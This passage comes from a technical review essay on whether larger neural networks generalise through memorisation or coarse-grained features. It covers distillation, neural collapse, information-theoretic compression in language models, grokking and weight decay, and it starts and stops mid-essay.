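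Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded, which pushes the hidden layer to discard what is specific to each image. With the full ImageNet training set, test accuracy rose by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell for two different architectures. The benefit on ImageNet disappeared when they used only a small part of the training set. On a version of ImageNet with very few images in some classes, the network could no longer predict those classes at all.

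One argument is that when a network sees many examples of a class, the features they share are likely to be real features of the class. When it sees only a few, the shared features may be coincidences in the sample, so the network does better to memorise each example separately. If this is right, coarse-graining should work best where sampling is dense, and memorisation where it is sparse. A network could do both, using coarse features for common cases and stored examples for rare ones.

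However, penalising the last layer moved some of the memorisation into earlier layers, and penalising all twelve layers brought no improvement. The gain on ImageNet may therefore have come from a change in where the network memorised rather than in how much it memorised.

Distillation gives stronger evidence that less memorisation can go with better predictions. It trains a student network to match a teacher network's predicted probabilities instead of learning only from the original labels. *What Do Larger Image Classifiers Memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) found that distillation reduced memorisation and improved generalisation. The reduction in memorisation was mostly on examples that networks memorise more as they get larger. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports the same combination for language models, where memorisation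 means reproducing passages of training text. These results show that ordinary training memorises more than good predictions require. They don't refute Feldman's theorem, because the teacher's probabilities carry information about each example that its label does not.

### Do larger networks gain most on rare cases?

If extra capacity mainly stores rare examples, larger networks should improve most on rare cases, and there is some evidence that they do. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) found that the average memorisation score soon levelled off as networks got wider, but the scores of the most strongly memorised images kept rising. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) cites earlier work in which larger language models did better on the long tail with the same amount of data.

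*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on storage alone. In their simplified model, a network has room for a fixed number of features and keeps the most useful ones. A feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each has features of strength 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first five features score 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, and the rare task's best feature scores 0.05. A network with room for four features therefore uses them all for the common task, however much data it has, while a fifth feature would go to the rare task.

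Huang and colleagues then trained language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two artificial tasks: comparing two tokens according to a hidden order of 100 tokens, and modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of these tasks, and they could also solve pairs that had been held out of training. For the comparison task, the models that succeeded represented the hidden order along a single direction in their first layer.

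The larger models therefore had their advantage on rare tasks, as the storage view predicts, but they had learned a shared structure instead of a list of answers. They couldn't have answered new pairs by looking for similar old ones, because the tokens were chosen at random and had no useful similarity until a model learned their order. Memory still seems to have helped, because larger models retained more of what they learned from one batch of rare examples and could build on it with the next. In small models, training on ordinary text undid that learning before the next batch arrived.

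*LongTail-Swap* also reports that language models trained on 100 million words handled rare words better than models trained on 10 million, even when those words had appeared equally often in both training sets. Storage alone doesn't explain this difference. The additional examples of other words must have helped, presumably by improving features that rare and common words share.

Other experiments on language models show that memorisation can support generalisation but doesn't guarantee it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts attached to an arbitrary token. Further training on half of the facts, with a meaningful prompt, let the models answer similar prompts about the other half. But in *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) found that extra pressure to memorise raised accuracy on benchmark questions they had put into the training data and barely changed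 it on unseen ones. The largest model responded to this pressure about twice as strongly as the smallest, so it memorised more without getting any better at unseen questions.

Storage and general ability may also be separable. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that ordinary training entangles memorised text with general language ability, which makes the text hard to remove. When they assigned each repeated passage its own set of neurons during training, the memorised text became easier to remove and the models still generalised well. However, they tested repeated passages, and Feldman's argument is about examples that appear once.

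### Outside the sampled region

A larger network might handle rare cases better by storing examples or by learning more features, so gains on rare cases are consistent with both views. The two views' predictions differ more clearly outside the sampled region. The larger network's advantage should vanish there if it only fits the data more closely, but if it has learned better coarse features, the advantage should persist wherever those features still predict the target.

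If direct fit is right, making a network larger should reduce its errors only within the range of its training data. Hasson and colleagues' sine experiment doesn't test this prediction, because they used only one size of network. One could test it by training networks of several sizes on the same stretch of the wave and comparing their errors inside and outside that stretch.

The boundary of the sampled region is harder to define for richer data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorising rare examples can help a network handle new combinations of their features. Such a combination lies outside the region if each whole input counts as a point, but arguably inside it if the network processes the features separately. Researchers would therefore need to define the region's boundary before training, because otherwise they could explain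 any success afterwards as interpolation.

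## Do larger networks learn coarser features, and do these cause generalisation?

A network's predictions on new data, inside or outside the sampled region, are only indirect evidence of its features. Researchers have also compared the hidden layers of networks of different sizes, and a few have tested whether changing the features changes the error.

### One wide network against many narrow ones

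A wide network has more features than a narrow one, so we would expect some of them to be new. Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Features?*, made the comparison fairer by pooling the features of many narrow networks. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, then versions with every layer narrowed by the same factor. At each width, they trained enough networks to match the wide one's parameter count and joined their last hidden layers. At a sixteenth of the full width, this took 254 networks, which together had almost 16 times as many features as the wide network.

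They then tried to reproduce each of the wide network's features as a weighted sum of the pooled features. The table's last column gives the share of the variation on test images that they couldn't reproduce. For the baseline in the first row, they used a second wide network with different starting weights.

| Width | Networks pooled | Training accuracy of each | Test accuracy of each | Share not reproduced |
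|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 99.99% | 95.29% | 5.1% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 99.98% | 94.56% | 4.1% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 99.81% | 92.72% | 6.1% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 96.12% | 89.30% | 12.1% |
| 1/16 | 254 | 86.81% | 84.30% | 18.5% |

Before training, the pooled features reproduced the wide network's features well at every width, so the difference came from training. The wide network couldn't fully reproduce the narrowest networks' features either, but the part it couldn't reproduce was less useful for classification. A linear classifier using only that part got 18% of test images right, where guessing gets 10%. It got 53% using only the part of the wide network's features that the 254 narrow networks couldn't reproduce.

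Wide networks therefore learn useful features that narrow ones lack. But the narrowest networks had not fitted their training data. Between full and quarter width, where training accuracy barely changes, the share not reproduced rises by only one percentage point, while test accuracy falls by 2.6 points. Most of the difference in features appears only when the network is too small to fit the data, so it is weak evidence about what spare capacity adds. The method also doesn't measure coarseness, since a feature can be hard to reproduce whether it merges many inputs or few.

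Duzgun and colleagues found similar differences in transformers trained on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, even their widest transformer reached only 86% accuracy on the training set, so it was not overparameterised in the sense of being able to fit the data exactly. At first, width made no notable difference to performance. The layer that turns words into vectors gave even narrow models many parameters, and width made a difference only after they replaced this layer with the output of a pretrained network.

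They also built an artificial task to show how width could help. Each input contains five signals, s₁ to s₅, each equal to +1 or −1, along with some noise. The answer is the sign of

s₁ + s₂ + s₃s₄s₅

The first two signals are enough to be right 75% of the time. The other three help only together, because their product can't be predicted better than chance without all of them. Duzgun and colleagues trained 300 networks with 100 units in the first layer. These networks got 74% of new examples right, and none learned the last three signals. A network with 30,000 first-layer units got every example right.

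In this task, a unit can learn a signal only if it responds to that signal at the start. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights, can also switch the unit off before the network has learned the other signals. A wide network starts with many units for each signal, so some survive. This is a working example of the lottery-ticket argument. But the narrow networks got only 75% of their training examples right, so the example shows only why a network might need more units to fit the data. It doesn't explain why adding units beyond that would help.

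### How many directions the features occupy

In *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, Li and Xu (2026) compared fully connected networks with nine hidden layers, all trained on MNIST. The first two hidden layers always had 2,048 units, and the other seven had between 64 and 4,096. Each network got at least 99.98% of the training digits right.

Their measure starts from the effective dimension of a layer, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which its activity varies appreciably across the data. A layer can have thousands of units and an effective dimension of only 20 if the units tend to vary together. Li and Xu proved that, under certain conditions and leaving out constants and logarithms, the generalisation gap is at most about

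√( (1/n) × Σ (d_l + d_{l−1}) r_{l−1} )

Here n is the number of training examples, d_l is the width of layer l, and r_{l−1} is the effective dimension of the activity entering it. Widening the layers raises the bound unless the features occupy fewer directions. Li and Xu call their full version of the sum the Riemannian dimension.

| Width of the last seven hidden layers | Parameters (millions) | Riemannian dimension (millions) | Effective dimension of the second hidden layer | Generalisation gap |
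|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.0 | 64.3 | 2,048 | 2.05% |
| 128 | 6.2 | 61.0 | 2,045 | 1.87% |
| 256 | 6.7 | 55.9 | 2,037 | 1.91% |
| 512 | 8.4 | 53.2 | 2,019 | 1.86% |
| 1,024 | 14.2 | 52.7 | 1,925 | 2.15% |
| 2,048 | 35.2 | 49.7 | 1,460 | 1.60% |
| 4,096 | 114.9 | 48.0 | 1,009 | 2.10% |

The Riemannian dimension fell by a quarter as the number of parameters rose 19-fold. The coarse-graining view would predict this, but the change was mostly in one layer. From the narrowest network to the widest, the layers' effective dimensions fell by a total of 1,062, and the second hidden layer accounted for 1,039 of that, even though its width never changed. The last three hidden layers had effective dimensions between 11 and 15 at every width, not far above the number of classes.

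Across the seven networks, the generalisation gap was barely correlated with the Riemannian dimension (about 0.14). The gaps differ by about half a percentage point at most, so MNIST may be too easy to reveal an effect. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, the gap did shrink along with the dimension, from 7.5% to 5.8%, but Li and Xu made those networks deeper instead of wider. The bound doesn't explain the small gaps either. For the widest MNIST network it is about 28 if the missing constant is near 1, and a gap in error rates can't exceed 1.

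It is also doubtful that the measure captures coarse-graining. A layer could place every training digit at a different point along one line, and so have a single direction without merging any digits. Li and Xu also multiply each layer's activity by the size of the network's weights before counting directions, and they choose the resolution separately for each network. As a result, the same raw CIFAR-10 images had an effective dimension of 384 in the shallowest ResNet and 0 in the deepest. A lower number therefore doesn't have to mean that a network has discarded more detail.

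### Changes in the weights

The only result that Krakauer and colleagues accepted as a real internal reorganisation was a change in the weight spectrum at the peak in test error. In published work, the same researchers have compared weights across datasets and labels rather than across network sizes. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained one convolutional architecture on small ImageNet pictures, sometimes with true labels and sometimes random ones. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so they aligned the layers of each pair of networks before comparing how the weights varied.

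They scored similarity on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 the level expected from two samples of the same distribution. Networks trained on true labels had a similarity of about 0.2 to networks trained on random labels. Networks trained on two different sets of random labels were much more alike, at least in the first five layers. So a network of fixed size learns different kinds of weights depending on whether the labels follow a pattern. Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2024) observed that feature learning concentrates the variation of the weights in relatively few directions.

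A change in the spectrum is weak evidence about the effect of network size unless the training settings stay fixed. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes an experiment that varied only the batch size, and the learning rate tied to it, in a single small image network. As the batches got smaller, a few directions first stood out from the rest, and then the whole spectrum became heavy-tailed, meaning that large values were much more common. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (2025) derives a link between the spectrum and generalisation for two simple kinds of network, where the spectrum reflects a balance between signal, noise and regularisation. A power law at the peak could therefore have several causes besides coarser features.

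### Compression in language models

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, provide the most direct evidence that larger networks compress more. They estimated how much information language models keep about the text they have read and how much they hold about the text that follows. Their method has four steps:

1. Scale the internal state at each token to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
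2. Pick 100 random directions and divide each state among them, with most of the weight on the closest.
3. Average these shares over all tokens and calculate the entropy of the result.
4. Do the same for the states that share a particular input, average over inputs, and subtract this from the entropy in step 3.

The difference estimates I(X;Z). Conklin and colleagues average it over the layers and divide by the largest possible entropy, so it lies between 0 and 1. To estimate I(Z;Y), they instead group the states by the text that follows.

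For example, suppose there are four directions and each state belongs entirely to the closest one. If the states are spread evenly over all four, their entropy is 2 bits. If the states for any given input are spread evenly over two, 1 bit of uncertainty remains once the input is known, so the states carry 1 bit about the input, or 0.5 on the normalised scale. If 1.2 bits remain after grouping the states by the following token, the states carry 0.8 bits about the target.

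Conklin and colleagues divide the second quantity by the first and call the result optimality, which is 0.8 in this example. A value of 1 would mean that every bit the model keeps about the input is also about the target. For real text, even the best possible compression may score below 1, because a model may need to keep some extra information about the input to predict what follows.

They applied this to OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved throughout training. The models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters first gained information about the following text. They then discarded information about the input and moved towards an optimality of 1, much as the information bottleneck theory predicts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, this second phase began when the training loss started to level off. The 1-billion-parameter model went through the first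 phase, but then fluctuated and slowly moved away from the bound.

This supports the idea that a network needs a certain size to compress well, but the Pythia models showed the opposite. They are a cleaner comparison because they all trained on the same text, with the same batch size and number of steps. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still adding information about its input late in training. Conklin and colleagues think the larger model was undertrained, since the Pythia models saw only about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model.

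The number of training tokens per parameter fits this reading. The larger Pythia model, with about 43 tokens per parameter, hadn't begun to compress, while the smaller one, with about 214, had. The smallest OLMo2 model, with roughly 4,000, and the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, with about 6,500, didn't approach the bound. Compression may therefore require both enough training and enough capacity for the amount of data. But these are only four models, they differ in other ways, and it is uncertain whether any of them counts as overparameterised.

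The larger models also weren't coarser in every respect. The two larger OLMo2 models held less information than the smallest one about the current token, but more about the tokens just before it. When Conklin and colleagues counted only one token on each side, the 7-billion-parameter model discarded information about the input while keeping what it held about the target. With three or four tokens on each side, it lost information about both. They suggest this is because the text before and after a point in a document is so similar in kind that a model can't easily compress one without the other.

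### Compression and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues then compared 47 language models from six families on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the models' average score.

| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the following text | 0.08 |
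| Optimality (the second divided by the first) | 0.52 |
| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Optimality accounts for about 27% of the variation in the rankings (a correlation of 0.52), even though the researchers measured it on ordinary web text rather than on the benchmark questions. Optimality did not predict how well models follow instructions, where the correlation was only 0.07.

The strongest predictor was how well a model's internal states distinguished answers that people preferred from answers they rejected. It accounted for about 58% of the variation, so which information a model keeps seems to matter more than how much it discards. But the preferred answers were often also more correct, which may be why this measure also predicted mathematics and reasoning scores.

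The estimates are rough. With 100 directions, a layer's entropy can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, whereas identifying one token in a vocabulary of 50,000 can take 15.6 bits. The method can't distinguish two states that point in nearly the same direction, even if the model easily can. Conklin and colleagues found the same two phases with 50 directions and with other text, so the pattern doesn't depend on those choices, but neither test checks for finer detail.

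Conklin and colleagues also had to limit the context to four tokens, because most longer sequences appear too rarely in the sample. A model that had memorised a long passage could therefore keep the details that identify the passage without affecting the estimate much. The correlation between compression and benchmark scores can't establish a cause. They calculated a version of the correlation that accounts for the number of parameters, but better training data, for example, could improve both compression and benchmark scores.

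### Did compression cause the improvement?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that small networks first fit their data and then generalise better by compressing the input. Their networks used tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose output always lies between −1 and 1. In 2018, Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that the compression Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured depended mostly on the activation function.

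A single unit shows how this can produce apparent compression. Suppose its inputs are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 and its weight is 1. The outputs are 0.46, 0.76 and 0.91, which fall into three different bins if we divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 bins. If training raises the weight to 5, the outputs become 0.987, 0.9999 and 0.999999, which all fall into the top bin. The measured information about the input drops from 1.6 bits to zero, although the three outputs still differ. A rectified linear unit with the same weight would output 2.5, 5 and 7.5, which are still far apart.

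Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks of rectified linear units, although these can generalise well. They also found networks that compressed but generalised badly. Tanh networks still compressed when every training step used the whole dataset. Such steps contain no batch noise, so compression did not require the noise that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had proposed as its cause.

One of their results is more favourable to coarse-graining. When part of the input was irrelevant to the task, the hidden layers discarded information about that part, even in networks whose total information about the input kept rising. This happened while the networks were fitting the data, not in a later phase. A measure of total information, such as I(X;Z), can therefore miss the selective merging that the coarse-graining view describes.

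In 2019, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues added a small amount of noise to each unit so that the mutual information would be well defined. They traced the decline in mutual information to clustering, in which the states for inputs of the same class move closer together. Clustering is a real change in the network's geometry, and it resembles coarse-graining more than the saturation of tanh units does. But they too concluded that a network doesn't need to compress to generalise.

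These replies undermine the general claim that networks must compress to generalise, but a network might still benefit from compressing. They also apply to the language-model results, since Conklin and colleagues measured compression with a smoother version of the same binning. The models' states may have clustered around fewer directions without becoming indistinguishable to later layers.

### Neural collapse

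Clustering has an extreme form called neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho described in 2020. If training continues after a classifier has fitted every example, its last hidden layer gradually comes to map all the training examples of a class to almost the same point. The points for different classes also move as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the angle between any two of these points, measured from their common centre, approaches about 96 degrees.

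A fully collapsed layer represents the training set as coarsely as possible without losing the target. Identifying one of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 15.6 bits and identifying its class takes 3.3, so the layer has discarded 12.3 bits.

However, the map that stored training labels in the four-bit world also collapses its training examples perfectly, and it does no better than guessing on new ones. Collapse on the training set can therefore come from memorisation, so we need to check whether new examples of a class land near the same point.

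This was tested in 2022 by Like Hui, Mikhail Belkin and Preetum Nakkiran, who found that collapse often occurred on the training set but not on the test set. They concluded that collapse mainly describes how training fits the data, and that its connection to generalisation is unclear. Tomer Galanti, András György and Marcus Hutter had reported in 2021 that collapse does carry over to new examples, and even to classes the network had not been trained on.

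The disagreement may be partly about degree. A network that misclassifies 5% of its test images can't have collapsed fully on them, because full collapse would put every test example exactly on the point for its class, and the network would make no errors. Its test examples could still form loose clusters, which would be enough to help with prediction.

Hui and colleagues also found cases in which longer training made the last layer's features less useful for another task. This is a risk of coarse-graining towards a single target. If a network trained only to tell animals from vehicles collapsed completely, it would put cats and dogs at the same point and lose the information needed to distinguish them.

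### When learning features makes predictions worse

Leonardo Petrini and colleagues came closer to testing whether feature learning causes generalisation in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022). They compared networks that learn features with networks in the "lazy" regime, where the hidden layers barely change during training and the network behaves like a model with fixed features. This makes it possible to vary feature learning without changing the network's size.

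For fully connected networks trained to classify images, learning features made predictions worse than lazy training did. The learned features were sparse, so predictions depended on relatively few units. A sum of a few large contributions can change abruptly as the input changes, while a sum of many small ones varies smoothly. Slightly stretching or shifting part of an image rarely changes its label, so a good classifier should hardly react. The networks with sparse features reacted more than the lazy ones.

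Learning features improves image classification in convolutional networks. Petrini and colleagues also note that sparse features are essential when only a few directions in the input matter, as in the earlier example with two relevant bits out of 100. Feature learning therefore helps when the features it produces suit the task. Sparse features aren't necessarily coarse, but these experiments show that learning its own features doesn't always make a network generalise better.

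### Changing coarseness while holding size fixed

To show that coarse features cause the advantage of large networks, researchers would need to change how coarse a network's features are while keeping its size and its fit to the training data the same. They could add a term to the training objective that encourages or discourages merging inputs, then compare only networks that still fit every training example. They would have to measure the merging on held-out inputs, since memorisation can also merge training examples.

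Suppose a small network has a test error of 10% and a large one has 6%. Researchers could then train the large network to keep as much detail as the small one. If its error rises to 10%, coarseness explains the whole advantage. If it rises only to 7%, coarseness explains a quarter of it, and if it stays at 6%, coarseness explains none of it. They could also make the small network's features as coarse as the large one's and see whether its error falls. In both cases they would need to check which details had changed, because in the four-bit world a network that keeps only the second bit is just as coarse as one that keeps only the first.

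Becker and colleagues' random-label penalty comes close to such an intervention because it made the last layer coarser without changing the main network's size. But some of the memorisation moved to earlier layers, so it is unclear how much coarser the whole network became.

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) describes a more direct test of collapse, using networks that fit their training data long before they start to predict new data well. Collapse appeared around the time the networks began to generalise. But when the researchers pushed some networks towards collapse and prevented it in others, both groups generalised equally well. This is evidence that generalisation does not require collapse in the last layer. Earlier layers could still have formed coarse features, and the experiment did not test whether such features explain the advantage of larger networks.

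## Does abstraction need spare capacity or a shortage of it?

The experiments on neural collapse kept the network's size fixed, so they don't show whether large or small networks are more likely to form coarse features. Under the coarse-graining explanation, a network needs capacity left over after fitting its examples to form these features. Others argue that a shortage of capacity helps instead, because a network that can store every example can fit its training set without learning a rule, while one that can't has to find something its examples have in common.

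### The size of a lookup table

Modular addition is a good test case because we know both the table and the rule. In addition modulo 97, the count returns to 0 after 96, so 60 + 50 = 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose a network trains on a random half of them, or 4,704 pairs. Each answer is one of 97 numbers and takes log₂ 97 = 6.6 bits to specify, so a table of the training answers takes about 31,000 bits. To hold it, a network needs about 8,600 parameters at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, or about 40,000 at the 0.78 bits in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

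The rule is much shorter. It adds the two numbers and subtracts 97 if the result is 97 or more. It is also a coarse-graining, because it merges the 9,409 pairs into 97 groups, one for each answer, and keeps only 6.6 of the 13.2 bits that identify a pair. Each extra training pair makes the table longer but doesn't change the rule.

A network too small for the table can fit the training pairs only by using some pattern in them. How much does such a fit imply about new cases? Suppose a network can compute at most 2ᵇ different functions, and its n training examples come from a source so large that new cases hardly ever repeat old ones. By the reasoning behind Baum and Haussler's bound, at most about 2ᵇaⁿ functions that get only a fraction a of new cases right will fit all n examples by luck. If this number is tiny, luck is a poor explanation of an exact fit, so the network's accuracy on new cases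 is very probably at least about

2^(−b/n)

The table applies this to 4,704 examples with 97 possible answers.

| Network's capacity (bits) | Share of the lookup table it could hold | Accuracy that an exact fit implies |
|---|---|---|
| 31,000 | 100% | 1% (chance) |
| 20,000 | 64% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 23% |
| 5,000 | 16% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 86% |

If a very small network fits its training data exactly, that is strong evidence that it has learned a rule, because it lacks the capacity to store the data as a lookup table. This evidence weakens quickly as the network grows. The argument also assumes that training reaches an exact fit. A small network may fail to reach one, so limited capacity doesn't ensure that it learns a rule.

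### When the data outgrow the network

Early work on storage limits studied a single unit that adds up its weighted inputs and outputs yes or no. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that such a unit can fit up to two random labels per weight. *Neural networks* (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023) recounts how physicists derived the same limit by another method in the late 1980s. Above this limit, typically no weights fit all the labels. If each weight can only be +1 or −1, the limit is about 0.83 labels per weight. Such a weight can store at most one bit, so at the limit the unit uses most of its storage.

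Transformers store much less information than the bits in their parameters could hold. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of each parameter from 16 bits to 32, the measured capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

They then trained models on short passages of web text, where a model can learn general patterns as well as memorise. To separate the two, they compared each model with a reference model that approximates text in general. If the reference model needs 150 bits to encode a passage and the trained model needs only 100, the 50-bit difference counts as memorised. As the training set grew, models memorised more until they reached capacity. After that, memorisation fell and the models began to predict new text better. Test loss rose as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity, then dropped rapidly once the dataset exceeded it.

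One theory is that a model has to share information between examples once it can no longer store them separately. But adding data both uses up spare capacity and gives the model more evidence about which patterns are real. Even a model with unlimited capacity would probably predict better after seeing more text. Testing the scarcity explanation requires an experiment that keeps the data fixed and changes the size of the network.

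In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) did this with single-digit addition and subtraction. They trained transformers on 196 of the 200 possible sums and held out the four that combine 5 and 7. Their smallest network, with 1,460 parameters, answered the held-out sums correctly in all 40 attempts. Networks with 5,260, 19,940 and 10.6 million parameters learned every sum in the training set and got none of the 40 right. The pattern held when every network had the same regularisation, and the largest network still failed after 1.5 million training steps.

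This is the most direct evidence that a shortage helps, but it is limited. There were only four held-out sums, and the successful network hadn't learned to add in general. On sums with numbers up to 19, it got 0% of the new additions and 4.75% of the new subtractions right. It's also unclear whether the network was short of capacity. Each answer is one of 19 numbers, so storing all 196 answers takes at most about 830 bits. A network with 1,460 parameters should hold about 1,100 bits at the lower of the two storage rates and 5,300 at the higher. But those rates come from larger networks, and a network of nearly the same size could recall only 8.2% of 50 facts about capital cities.

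Barron and White also trained networks on the sums and the capitals together. The smallest network got only 31% of the additions, 39% of the subtractions and 2% of the capitals right. If it was short of capacity, the shortage kept it from memorising the table or learning the rule.

### Stored examples and shared features

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, examined how a toy network's internal representations changed as its training set grew. Each input had 10,000 features, about ten of them active, and the network had to reconstruct the input from two hidden units. With few examples, the network spaced the examples evenly around a circle, and the features formed no clear pattern. With several thousand, it placed five features at the corners of a pentagon and largely ignored the rest. Test loss peaked between these regimes, although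 the data had no label noise.

The second regime is a very severe coarse-graining, and it partly reflects a shortage of capacity, since two units can't represent 10,000 features separately. But a shortage of room for examples explains the switch less well, because with unlimited numerical precision the two units could hold any number of examples with no active features in common, by placing them ever closer together on the circle.

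In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn tested whether weight decay sets the limit in practice. If it did, stronger weight decay should have made the network switch with fewer examples, but the switch point did not move. Jermyn then changed how often each feature was active. The network switched once each feature had appeared about ten times, which takes 10,000 examples if a feature is active in one input in a thousand. Networks with more hidden units followed this pattern less closely.

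This suggests that the network needs repeated evidence more than a shortage of capacity. A feature that appears only once is indistinguishable from the example that contains it. Repetition can also lead the network to treat a single example like a feature. When one example appeared five times among 30,000, the network stored it in one of the five places previously used for features.

### Memorising first and generalising later

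Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered in *Grokking* that a network can memorise its training set, predict new data badly for a long time, and then learn a rule that predicts new data well. Here, "grokking" refers only to this delayed improvement within one training run. Morris and colleagues also use the word for the improvement that comes with a larger dataset.

The clearest example in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" is division modulo 97. The network had about 400,000 parameters and trained on half the division table, so it had between ten and nearly fifty times the capacity it needed to store the answers. It fitted the training set in under 1,000 steps. It showed little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and its accuracy on new pairs became nearly perfect only close to step one million. So a network can find a rule without a shortage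 of capacity.

Spare capacity was not enough either. On a more complicated operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network memorised its training set but never generalised, even when trained on 95% of the table. The amount of data also mattered. On a table for combining rearrangements of five objects, networks trained on 25–30% of the entries took 40–50% longer to generalise for each percentage point of data removed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on training pairs and unseen pairs rose more or less together.

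In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Yiding Song and Hanming Ye explain the delay as a race between memorising the data and learning the rule. They measured how many passes through the data a transformer needed to learn modular division, and how many it needed to memorise the same number of random labels. The time to memorise depended mainly on the share of the network's capacity that the labels would fill. The table applies their fitted formulas to half the division table modulo 113. Storing that half takes about 43,000 bits, which requires about 55,000 parameters.

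| Parameters | Capacity compared with the table | Passes to memorise random labels | Passes to learn the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110,000 | 2 times | 6,800 | 240 |
| 276,000 | 5 times | 65 | 86 |
| 552,000 | 10 times | 14 | 40 |

The smallest of these networks has enough capacity to memorise the table, but memorising would take so long that the network learns the rule first. The largest memorises the table first and learns the rule later, which is called grokking. The actual switch from learning the rule first to memorising first happened in networks about a third smaller than the formulas predict.

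For several moduli, the smallest networks that learned both the training pairs and the new ones had slightly fewer parameters than storing the table would require. Scarcity alone can't explain why these networks got nearly all the new pairs right, though the result seems to support the scarcity argument. The earlier calculation shows that an exact fit at this size implies almost nothing about new cases, so something else in the architecture or training must have favoured the rule.

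Song and Ye also predicted that with a modulus above about 168, no network of any size would consistently memorise first, because the table would be too large. This was roughly right, as they found a few exceptions at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) found that, across 384 combinations of settings, doubling the training data cut the time to generalise by about three-quarters, while doubling the width cut it by about a sixth. But it tested only three widths, and even the narrowest networks had about 100,000 parameters, enough to store nearly all of the tables. Song and Ye, whose range included much smaller networks, found that doubling the number of parameters more than halved the time. Adding parameters may therefore speed up learning most when a network has little spare capacity.

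*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) reports that smaller models need larger datasets before they grok. This is hard to reconcile with the scarcity argument, which predicts that a smaller network should need less data before it stops memorising, because the same dataset fills more of its capacity.

### Why a penalty on weights can favour the rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain why a network would stop using a memorised lookup table even when it has room for one. Once a network gets every training example right, it can still lower its loss by becoming more confident, which usually takes larger weights. Weight decay penalises large weights, so the total loss is lowest when the network relies on whichever mechanism gives the most confidence for a given size of weights.

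Memorising needs more squared weight for every extra example, while a rule needs the same amount however many examples there are. Suppose the rule needs 1,000 units of squared weight and memorising needs half a unit per example. Memorising then needs less than the rule below 2,000 examples and more above that. Doubling the weight decay doubles the penalty on both, so the crossover stays at 2,000.

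Varma and colleagues tested this with addition modulo 113. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random labels and found that larger datasets required larger weights for the same confidence. In networks that had learned the rule, the weights required did not depend on dataset size. They then took a network that had learned the rule from the full addition table and trained it further on a small part of the table. When that part was below a critical size, the network's accuracy on the other pairs fell almost to zero. The critical size did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

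The network had the same number of parameters throughout. It had already learned the rule and had room to keep it, but with so few examples, a memorised table needed smaller weights than the rule did. This partly reconciles the two sides, because a network can have plenty of spare storage while weight decay still pushes it towards solutions with smaller weights.

### Grokking with fixed features

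Grokking does not by itself show that a network has formed new features. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that it can occur in ridge regression, which has no hidden layer. In the earlier regression example with features (3, 1) and target 3, gradient descent starting from weights (0, 1) first reaches (0.6, 1.2), which fits the training example exactly. Very weak weight decay then slowly moves the weights almost to the minimum-norm solution, (0.9, 0.3), and halving the decay doubles the time this takes. If the correct weights are (1, 0), the squared distance from them falls from 1.6 to 0.1 long after the training error has reached zero.

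The starting weights matter here because they contain a component that the training example can't correct. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) likewise trace the delay before a network generalises to the size of its weights. They produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. A long delay is therefore not a sign of abstraction, although the rule a network eventually learns may be.

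Weight decay isn't essential either. In Power and colleagues' division example, the network generalised without it, although in a separate comparison weight decay more than halved the data needed, relative to most other changes they tried. Varma and colleagues call generalisation without weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation. They suggest that gradient descent is already biased towards efficient solutions and that weight decay strengthens this bias.

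### When memorising is cheaper

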